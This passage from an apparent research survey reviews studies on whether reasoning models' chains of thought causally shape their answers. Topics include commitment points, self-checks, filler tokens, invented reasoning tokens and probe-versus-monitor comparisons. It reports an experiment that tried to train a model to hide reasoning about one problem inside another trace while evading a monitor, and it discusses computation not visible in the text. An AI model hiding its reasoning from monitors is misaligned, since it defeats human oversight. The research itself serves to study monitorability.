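Restarting the model partway through its trace tests the earlier role, because the model has to write the rest again. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses restarts to look for steps that durably change a model's expected score by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 models with reasoning mode turned off almost always produce at least one such step when responding to AIME problems. These steps are less common on GSM8K and MATH-500, where the models are more often right.

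## Whether reasoning written after the answer has settled does anything

Scalena and colleagues look for the point in each trace where the answer forms, then compare what happens before and after it. This separates the text that led to the answer from the text that came after it, which corrupting one step at a time can't do.

### The commitment boundary

They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, AIME 2025, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and compared each answer with the one it gave after the full trace, whether or not that final answer was correct.

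If p_i is the model's confidence after sentence i, the gain from that sentence is Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest gain. Each point in the trace also belongs to one of three stages, depending on a threshold halfway between the confidence with no trace and the confidence with the full trace:

- *No guess*: confidence is at or below the threshold.
- *Passing guess*: confidence is above the threshold, but the answer differs from the final one.
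- *Final guess*: confidence is above the threshold and the answer matches the final one.

In the pen example, confidence in 10.80 rises from 0.30 to 0.98, so the threshold is 0.64. The model has no guess after step 1, when confidence is 0.35, and reaches its final guess at step 2, when confidence is 0.90. If it had answered 12 euros with a probability of 0.70 before applying the discount, 12 euros would have been a passing guess.

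Every trace has a largest gain, so finding a boundary shows little by itself, and the size of that gain is better evidence. In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, the model's confidence was mostly close to its starting or final level. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace, and nearly all the forced answers matched the final one.

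The text before the boundary looks much more like a search. Many gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 went through one or more passing guesses, to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.69. These traces averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final guess averaged 306. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to include the same passing guesses.

The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace for the Gemma model and after 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. It depended more on the model family than on the benchmark. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents choosing actions. The agents changed their preference six times on average before settling on an action about halfway through the trace, with a median of 524 tokens left.

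If the text after the boundary is useless, a model should be able to stop there without losing accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognize the final-guess stage and end the trace. They report savings of up to 55 percent of the trace "with negligible impact on model performance" in their abstract, but up to 35 percent in their conclusion. The loss in accuracy isn't always negligible. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first sign of a final guess saved 39 percent of the tokens but kept only 89 percent of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent for a saving of only 6 percent.

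Some of these losses occur because probes signal too early that the answer has settled, so they don't measure the value of the text written after it actually settles. They show that this point is easier to find in a finished trace than in one the model is still writing.

### Corrupting the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers on one side of the boundary at a time, adding or subtracting up to 5, and forced the model to answer. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b with AIME 2025.

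| Where the numbers changed | Text the model saw | Answer survived, 20% of numbers changed | Answer survived, 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the boundary | Only the text up to the boundary | 61% | 27% |
| After the boundary | The whole trace | 95% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary is clearly more harmful than damage after it. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has "little to no impact" on the final prediction. That conclusion fits the 95 percent result better than the 72 percent result. With half the later numbers changed, the model gave a different answer in 28 percent of runs, so it must have been using some of that text when it answered.

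If altering the later reasoning changes the final answer, the model may have only copied the altered figure from a sentence that restated the answer, so the change doesn't mean the later reasoning did any computing. Unaltered later reasoning usually agrees with what comes before it, so the model could read it every time without it affecting the answer.

The two conditions also differ in more than where the numbers were changed. The model still had an intact derivation when the changes came after the boundary, but when they came before it, the model had no other text and could not continue, so it had no chance to detect the error later. A fairer comparison would keep the whole trace in both conditions. That could test whether intact reasoning after the boundary protects the answer from earlier errors, which the present design can't do.

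The choice of traces also makes the contrast larger. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining traces, the model needed something from the text before the boundary, so damaging that text was likely to make its answers worse. The filter also removes many easy questions on which the whole trace might be decorative, so we can infer little from the results about how common decorative reasoning is overall.

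They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the confidence measure couldn't distinguish the two answers. This removed 57 percent of the Gemma model's 90 traces on AIME 2025, so its early boundary on that benchmark is based on few traces.

### How often the answer switches

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use a simpler marker, the last point at which the forced answer changes. They report that, on average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. When the answer never changed, it was the same one the model gave with no reasoning.

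The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.2 | 647 (41% of the trace) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 3.6 | 555 (36%) |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 148 (65%) |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19% | 7.2 | 847 (43%) |

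The token counts seem to leave out traces in which the answer never changed, because otherwise the share for choosing a tool would be close to 100 percent. So the reasoning contributed even less to the final choice of tool than the 41 percent implies, which fits the early tool-calling decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. On mathematics, the model usually did change its answer, often several times.

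In many of the changes, the model switched to another answer for a sentence or two and then switched back. This happened about three times per trace on mathematics and twice on multiple-choice questions. Datta and colleagues treat these reversals as noise and also report smoothed results, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted for several sentences. On mathematics, smoothing cuts the average number of changes from 7.2 to 1.6. The raw results average about 550 tokens after the last change, not 760, so the headline figures fit the smoothed results better.

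Smoothing is reasonable for deciding when to stop, but a brief reversal could also reflect a real doubt that came up in the reasoning and was rejected. Forced answering can't distinguish this from a reversal that occurs because the model was partway through a calculation and output the most recent number.

The pattern also holds on harder benchmarks, though less uniformly. Without smoothing, 46 percent of the trace came after the last change of answer on GPQA-Diamond and 16 percent on AIME 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the share was 50 percent and accuracy was 5 percent. Most of those stable answers must have been wrong, so a stable answer may mean only that the model has run out of useful things to try.

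Datta and colleagues could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points or less. Larger savings reduced accuracy much more on mathematics, where a general-purpose probe that saved 1,048 tokens lowered it by 19 points. As with the commitment boundary, the last change can be identified only once the trace is finished.

### "Wait" and "let me check"

Reasoning models often appear to question themselves. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and found them about equally common before and after the answer settled. For example, about 12 percent of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" in both parts. They conclude that such language doesn't indicate whether a model is still revising its answer.

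Boppana and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion. They had another model look for *inflection points* (backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations) in DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions. They then compared the 215 traces in which their probe stayed confident throughout with the other 307.

| Inflections per step | Probe confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
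| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

A 100-step trace would have about two inflections if the probe was confident throughout and between four and five otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B showed a similar difference, with 5.3 inflections per 100 steps when the probe was confident throughout and 9.6 otherwise. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that inflections reflect real uncertainty.

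Their abstract says that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence, which is too strong. Given DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 inflections per step, roughly 15 percent of them must have come from traces where the probe was confident throughout. A difference between traces also doesn't show that an inflection changes anything. Harder questions could make the model less confident and, separately, make it write more sentences expressing doubt.

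Boppana and colleagues checked whether inflections in the reasoning occurred within ten steps of shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as otherwise. The effect did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the model, the size of the window and the size of the shift.

Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Boppana and colleagues compare confident traces with less confident ones, while Scalena and colleagues compare two parts of the same trace. Scalena and colleagues' filter also removes nearly all the traces in which the model was confident from the start. A model could write more sentences expressing doubt on questions it finds hard, as Boppana and colleagues found, and spread them evenly across each trace, as Scalena and colleagues found.

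The two studies also count different things. Scalena and colleagues count a sentence like "But the discount applies to the total" because it starts with "But". Boppana and colleagues told their labeling model to flag only "genuine course changes", so it should have skipped that sentence. Applying both methods to the same traces would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

Other work suggests that a model's useful checks tend to come before its answer has formed, and that this timing matters more than the wording. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes local checks, made in the middle of reasoning, from checks of a complete answer, though both can begin with "wait". Local checks were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace against 6.1. When they replaced an earlier statement, the replacement was more likely to be right, and the model was more likely to use it in reaching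 a correct answer. Checks of the complete answer mostly ended by restating it.

Zhou and colleagues came close to directly testing whether expressions of doubt affect the answer. At 96 points where a small model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying it had made a mistake and would redo the solution. When forced to answer immediately afterward, the model was still correct 92 percent of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, it finished with the correct answer in 96 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent without the inserted sentence. A general expression of doubt therefore had almost no effect on a correct answer. The experiment did not test whether it would help the model abandon a wrong one.

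### Checking as insurance

People's checks of their own work can be worthwhile even though they usually find nothing wrong, and the same may be true of a model's later reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that some self-checks barely move a model's answer, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85 to 95 percent of rechecks only confirm earlier work. Both results are compatible with useful checks, because even a perfect check would find nothing when the earlier work was right.

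Measuring from the boundary makes this problem worse. Suppose a model is confident of a wrong answer, checks it near the end of the trace and corrects it. Confidence in the final answer then rises most at the correction, so the method classifies the check as reasoning *before* the boundary. The last-change measure of Datta and colleagues works the same way. Because a successful late correction shifts the boundary later, the text after the boundary consists almost entirely of checks that changed nothing, which makes it a biased sample for judging whether late checks are useful.

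*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the first complete answer, wherever it comes in the trace. The study covered eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. It used another model to mark each candidate answer and treated the text after the first one as reflection. More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Yet the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. Reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all the tokens.

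Whether the insurance pays depends on three quantities. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong when the model first settles on it, c the chance that further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The expected gain in accuracy is:

gain = e × c − (1 − e) × s

Suppose a model settles on wrong answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. Further reasoning corrects 30 of those and makes 9 of the 900 right answers wrong, which raises accuracy from 90 to 92.1 percent. The extra reasoning changes whether the answer is correct on only 39 questions, so it appears to do nothing on the other 961.

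The risk of turning right answers wrong matters because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this risk in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took 379 points where a forced answer was correct, regardless of how the original traces ended, and continued the reasoning four times from each. Of these continuations, 3.6 percent ended with a wrong answer. At that rate, further reasoning in the example above would turn about 32 right answers wrong, more than canceling the 30 corrections. The rate for settled answers is probably lower, since some of the correct forced answers may have been lucky early guesses. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the correct answer.

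The best evidence that further reasoning can save a model from a wrong answer comes from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. At 90 of the same points, they inserted a statement that a recheck had produced a particular wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32 percent of the time and usually gave the planted answer. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 94 percent of the time, almost the same as without the planted statement.

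A planted answer may be unusually easy to reject, though, because the correct reasoning is still there just before it. A model's own mistake often affects everything that follows. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that when the first step of a trace points to a wrong answer, the final answer is usually wrong too. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports similar trouble in ten agents that work in a computer terminal. They checked a completed solution more than 99 percent of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93 percent of the time, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

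Models also seem to do their extra checking on the wrong problems. Kang, Deng and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones, although mistakes are more common on the hard ones. One possible reason is that the training reward doesn't penalize length.

The later text may have uses that no test of the current answer can detect. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling it useless, and suggest that it could help a model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions. It may also be useful for training. Kang, Deng and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer traces gave about 4 points higher accuracy, and almost all of the gain came from better first answers. The later text may therefore teach a model something even when it didn't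 change the answer in its own trace.

### An experiment on rare corrections

To test the insurance argument, researchers would need to choose the settling points without knowing how the traces end. They could use the first point where the forced answer has stayed the same for several sentences with at least 90 percent confidence. Some of those answers would be wrong, and only in those cases could the later reasoning help by correcting them.

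From each point, the researchers would compare three conditions:

1. The model answers immediately.
2. The model continues freely, many times over.
3. The model continues, but the researchers replace each check with a restatement of about the same length.

The results would be reported separately for answers that were right and wrong at the settling point. If checking guards against mistakes, letting the model continue freely should correct some of the wrong answers, and replacing the checks should remove most of those corrections. If the later reasoning is decorative, all three conditions should give about the same accuracy, even where the settled answer was wrong. If the model corrects its mistakes just as often without the checks, some other part of the later text is causing the corrections.

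Zhou and colleagues have compared stopping with continuing when a model's answer is already correct. The same comparison is still missing for wrong answers that a model reached by itself and holds with confidence. Koh and colleagues hint at what it might show, since accuracy fell when they stopped a model from reasoning past points where its trial answer had looked reliable.

The experiment would have to be large. With the rates in the invented example, 1,000 settling points would give 30 corrections and 9 spoiled answers, a net gain of 21 with a standard error of about 6. With 100 points, the expected net gain and its standard error would both be about 2, and researchers would often conclude that the later reasoning did nothing.

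## Whether models can compute without meaningful words

Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, removes the words but keeps the extra forward passes. If the model does as well with dots as with its own reasoning, the words are decorative, even though the model needs the tokens.

The comparison requires three accuracies: A when the model answers at once, F when it answers after filler, and T when it answers after a written trace. The share of the trace's benefit that filler reproduces is:

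share = (F − A) / (T − A)

A share of 1 means the words added nothing on that task. A share near 0 means either that the benefit came from the words or that the model hasn't learned to use filler.

Dots can help because later tokens can draw on the activations at every dot. The model could look up one fact at one dot and a second at another. But unlike the written steps in the serial-computation argument, dots can't carry a result back to the first layer. More dots therefore let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let it carry out a longer chain of steps.

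### Early failures and a trained success

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning traces with dots and found that it was no more accurate than when it answered immediately. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Either transformers can't use filler tokens, or these models hadn't learned to.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to compute without meaningful words. They trained small models, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their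 second digits.

This puzzle suits filler because the work divides into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third string that completes the triple. At the answer, it only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

With 12 strings, models that answered at once reached 66 percent accuracy, close to chance, even though they trained for five times as many steps. Models with dots reached 100 percent, the same as with a written list of pair sums, so dots gave the full benefit of the written list. On a second puzzle, accuracy was 78.7 percent at once, 93.6 percent with dots and 95.1 percent with written steps, so dots gave 91 percent of the improvement that written steps did. Replacing the words with dots therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all on these two puzzles, at least for models with the right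 training.

In that training, half of the examples had dots, and the other half had written steps that a model could carry out in parallel. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 percent accuracy on a longer version of 3SUM. Models also failed to learn to use dots from traces whose later steps depended on earlier results. People's written reasoning often has this serial form, so training on ordinary text may do little to teach models to use filler.

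### What large models gain from filler

Some large models can use filler text to answer more accurately, without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45.2 percent when it answered at once and 51.0 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots, lorem ipsum and several repeats of the problem worked about as well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3.

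With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the same problems, so the share was only 0.13. Longer filler didn't close the gap. Accuracy was 51.5 percent with counting to 1,000 and 50.2 percent with counting to 3,000. One would expect this plateau if filler adds room for parallel work but no depth, although very long filler might also just distract the model.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each of their four tasks has a definite intermediate value. A model might have to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, or solve a short chain of equations with made-up variable names.

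| Task | Model | Answering at once | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

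The three-point gain on two-fact addition is the net result of larger changes. Filler turned about 9 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned roughly 6 percent from right to wrong.

Neither of these models was trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning. Kimi K2.5, a successor that was, showed similar gains from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning trace. Its accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent on the equations and from 39 to 48 percent on two-fact addition. When prompted to write the filler itself, it followed the required format in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent with dots and 45.8 percent with counting. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports that filler also greatly helps the most capable models answer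 questions that chain two or three facts.

Other results are less regular. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and report gains of up to 13 percentage points, but several models gained nothing. These are some of their results with counting as the filler:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
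|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% → 57% | 72% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% → 62% | 96% → 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% → 33% | 71% → 78% |
| GLM-5 | 12% → 13% | 42% → 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% → 10% | 70% → 69% |

Baherwani and colleagues also list a gain of 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, which is probably far too high. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and they discarded those responses. The remaining responses were probably for easier problems. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by starting its answer for it, but the interface to Opus 4.6 doesn't allow that.

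The kind of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B, including animal names, prime numbers and the digits of pi. All of them helped when the task was to count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped on multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt most when the prompt contained no solved examples helped most when it contained five or ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 91 percent to almost zero, largely because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

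Greenblatt found no significant gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on generated arithmetic, while Brauer and colleagues found that filler nearly doubled its accuracy on systems of equations. A single test with one kind of filler can therefore miss an ability a model has, so the failures in 2023 don't prove that the older models could never benefit.

### Reading and moving the hidden values

Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values in the activations at the filler positions. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon are 74 and 6, so for that question they could check whether 74, 6 or 80 was the most likely number at each layer and position.

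In DeepSeek V3, the first number was easiest to read at the start of the filler, the second at a later dot, and the sum at the answer position in the last few layers. On questions the model answered correctly, the lens found the first number 79 percent of the time, the second 58 percent and the sum 89 percent, each at the place where it was easiest to read. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, because a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to show the right one in its last layers. The readable numbers are stronger evidence because they rule out failed retrieval in many cases.

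They also built a decoder that works without the correct values. It collects the 50 tokens that stand out most in the filler activations for one question compared with other questions, and gives the list to another language model, which guesses what the first model was computing. With the better of two guessing models, the decoder recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. The guesses relied partly on context. Removing all non-number tokens from the list, such as the names of chemical elements, cut the success rate on two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3 from 82 to 36 percent.

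A readable value may still have no effect on the answer, as Dalton's experiments with carries showed. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues moved the key-value cache of the filler from one question to another. This cache holds the numbers a model stores for each token and can use when processing later tokens. For example, one question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. The researchers would run both questions, then replace the cache at the dots in the first with the cache at the dots in the second. If the model uses what it stored there, 107 should become a more likely answer to the Mozart question.

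In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. On the equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35 percent of those cases, but to the other question's answer only 6 percent of the time.

On two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues could use the lens to read the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93 percent of the shift in rank from transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. This makes it hard to argue that the values the lens detected were only a by-product. But the model usually kept its original answer after a transplant, perhaps because it could still use the question directly, so the filler is only one source for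 the answer.

### Other explanations for the gain

Filler could also improve accuracy without the model computing anything there. For example, it might cue the model to take more care with the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing the sentence that told Opus 4.5 to expect filler. Its accuracy on multiplication barely changed, from 80.7 to 80.8 percent. The filler itself could still be a cue, and the collapse of Qwen3.5-397B shows that filler can change how a model behaves.

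Varying the filler's position is a better test, because the activations at the dots can reflect the question only if the dots come after it. With filler before the question, Opus 4.5 scored 73.4 percent on multiplication, close to its 71.8 percent without filler, and its accuracy on arithmetic fell slightly. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler placed there. A cue would probably have some effect in either position, so these results favor the explanation that the model computes at the dots.

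Other models do gain a little from meaningless text before the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted long rows of slashes there and measured improvements of 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on MATH-500 in six models. They attribute the gains to changed activations rather than to calculation at the slashes. The extra tokens take a small amount of attention away from the real ones, which scales down what each real token receives and adds a nearly constant shift, so fewer activations in the first layer are close to zero. Changing those activations directly, without adding tokens, produced similar improvements. This mechanism could account for gains of a point or two, but it doesn't explain why filler helps so much more after the question than before it.

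The most direct challenge comes from an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues. Without solved examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. They then prevented the model from attending to any earlier text, including the question, while it processed the filler. Accuracy was still 60.7 percent, so nearly all of the gain remained even though the model can't have been multiplying the two numbers at the filler positions.

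This result can't be assumed to hold for every model. The gain was under four points, in a model that benefits from filler only in some settings, and the transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that DeepSeek V3's filler positions hold information about the particular question. But the transplants don't show how much of DeepSeek V3's gain depends on that information. When filler is present, DeepSeek V3 attends less to the question at the answer position. At one middle layer, the question's share of that attention fell from about 16 percent to 3 or 4 percent, and much of the difference went to the filler. A model whose attention has shifted this way would react to altered filler even if it could have answered just as well without any.

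Running the blocking test on DeepSeek V3's systems of equations would help show whether computation at the dots causes the rise from 31 to 61 percent. If the rise disappeared when the model couldn't attend to the question from the dots, that computation would be the likely cause. If most of the rise remained, the readable values would matter less than they appear to.

### How filler differs from a written derivation

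The systems of equations also let researchers compare what happens inside the model with and without words. In one problem, the variable bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. Solving it step by step gives 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find where such values appeared in DeepSeek V3, combining 500 problems in each of three conditions.

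- When the model answered at once, the values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers.
- With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

The model therefore seems to spread its ordinary single pass over more positions when it produces the dots. This fits the theory that filler adds width without depth, since the model still has to complete the whole chain from 50 to 129 in one pass through the layers.

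The written condition also gives some evidence against the detached narrator. If the model had worked out the whole chain in advance and the text only reported it, the later values should have been readable well before the model wrote them, but on this task they mostly weren't. The evidence is limited because a combined picture of 500 problems can hide a faint early copy of a value, and a value that appears just before the model writes it might only be the next word. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as visual and based on a single task, and they don't claim to have shown that the model uses two different methods.

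Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from explicit reasoning on the same problems. The detached-narrator view therefore gets only partial support from filler. Large models can do some useful computation while the text says nothing, so silence in a trace doesn't mean that nothing is happening. But for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, about seven-eighths of the trace's benefit disappeared along with the words. (Models newer than these may do better, since the ability appeared only as models improved.)

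The results with dots also leave open whether models do hidden work while they write ordinary sentences. In principle, a model could use the words of a trace about one problem as filler while it works on another. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this with pairs of grade-school math problems. The model wrote a trace for each problem, and the reward depended on its answer to the second one. In one version, the reward also fell if a monitor detected content about the second problem in the first trace.

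The model responded by writing nearly empty first traces and still answered 96.5 percent of the second problems correctly. Deleting the first trace lowered accuracy to 94.4 percent, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy, so the model was not using anything the trace contained. In another version, which rewarded a short second trace relative to the first, the model made the first one longer. Training it to make better use of filler also failed, although reinforcement learning gave it strong preferences among the kinds of filler. These failures come from one model, but Pfau and colleagues also had difficulty training much smaller models to use filler.

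### Reasoning in invented tokens

Another way to remove the words is to train a model to reason in tokens that have no meaning to people. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and let it write up to 128 of them before each response. The training had three parts:

1. The model saw a question and a written solution, followed by a series of the new tokens and then the response. While producing the response, it could attend to the question and the new tokens but not to the written solution, so anything useful from the solution had to pass through the new tokens.
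2. The model learned to produce the new tokens from the question alone. The researchers alternated this step with the first one for three rounds.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded series of tokens that led to good responses.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8 percent accuracy with an average of 144 tokens in total. A version with comparable training in ordinary written reasoning reached 92.6 percent with 1,671 tokens, about 11.6 times as many. A model trained with pause tokens, which are all identical, reached only 78.6 percent, below the original model's 82.4 percent.

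The new tokens differ from filler because the model chooses them. A token picked from 64 options can carry up to six bits of information to later passes, while a dot that is always the same carries none. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the new tokens, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, so their order mattered. Shuffling the steps of ordinary written reasoning lowered accuracy somewhat more, from 92.6 to 81.6 percent.

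These results count against the idea that a model has to reason in words people can read, but not against the serial-computation view, which doesn't depend on the tokens being readable.

How much the new tokens contribute is less clear. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on responses without any separate reasoning already scored 85.8 percent on MATH-500, using 394 tokens per problem. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the model with the new tokens scored 24.4 percent, close to the 25.6 percent of the version that reasons in words, but it used 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of those were new tokens. The other 3,300 or so were ordinary text in the response, where the model could write out its reasoning.

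## Whether reasoning becomes necessary as problems get harder

The model that Ramji and colleagues trained wrote far more text on AIME 2025 than on the easier MATH-500. This fits a possible compromise between the two views, that a trace is decorative when the model could have answered at once and necessary when it couldn't.

Testing this conditional view, like testing the serial-computation view, requires a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of terms in a sum. If it is right, then as problems get harder by that measure, the answer should become readable later in the trace, and both errors in the trace and turning reasoning off should reduce accuracy more.

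### An easier benchmark and a harder one

Boppana and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and most of its questions mainly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which more often take several steps.

The researchers used a probe, forced answering and a monitor to predict the model's final answer at each point in a trace. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and used them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe was right 88 percent of the time, averaged over the whole trace. A probe given only one token's activations was right 32 percent of the time, so the answer isn't readable at every token.

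On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the first step, while the monitor took much longer to become as accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the models often reason for show on the easier questions and actually reason on the harder ones.

They summarize the contrast in a *performativity rate*, which compares how fast two methods improve over the trace:

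rate = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy |

The rate is the slope of the monitor's smoothed accuracy curve minus the slope of the probe's, averaged over points at every 5 percent of the trace. Suppose both curves are straight lines, and the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over the trace while the monitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.40. The monitor's accuracy improved more as the text accumulated because the probe's was already high at the start.

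| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probes may work less well on GPQA-Diamond because they weren't trained on it, which would shrink the gap there. But forced answering needs no training and gives nearly the same rates, so this can't be the main explanation.

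A rate near zero is weaker evidence of real reasoning than it looks. The rate would also be zero if the probe led the monitor by 30 points from beginning to end, because the slopes would be equal. Boppana and colleagues describe all three methods as starting near chance on GPQA-Diamond. But according to an appendix, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40 percent of the questions at the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, so at least one was right on about 60 percent. If each had scored 25 percent, the chance rate, that figure could have been at most 50 percent, so some answers to the hard questions must have been available early too.

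GPT-OSS is a more obvious problem for the conditional view, since its rate on the hard benchmark is still about half its rate on the easy one, possibly because the rate depends on how openly the text states the model's leanings. If GPT-OSS works something out during the trace without writing it down, the probe improves and the monitor doesn't. The formula also drops the sign of the difference, so one can't tell from 0.227 whether the probe or the monitor was improving faster. Such a gap is compatible with the model needing its trace.

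### Stopping when the probe is confident

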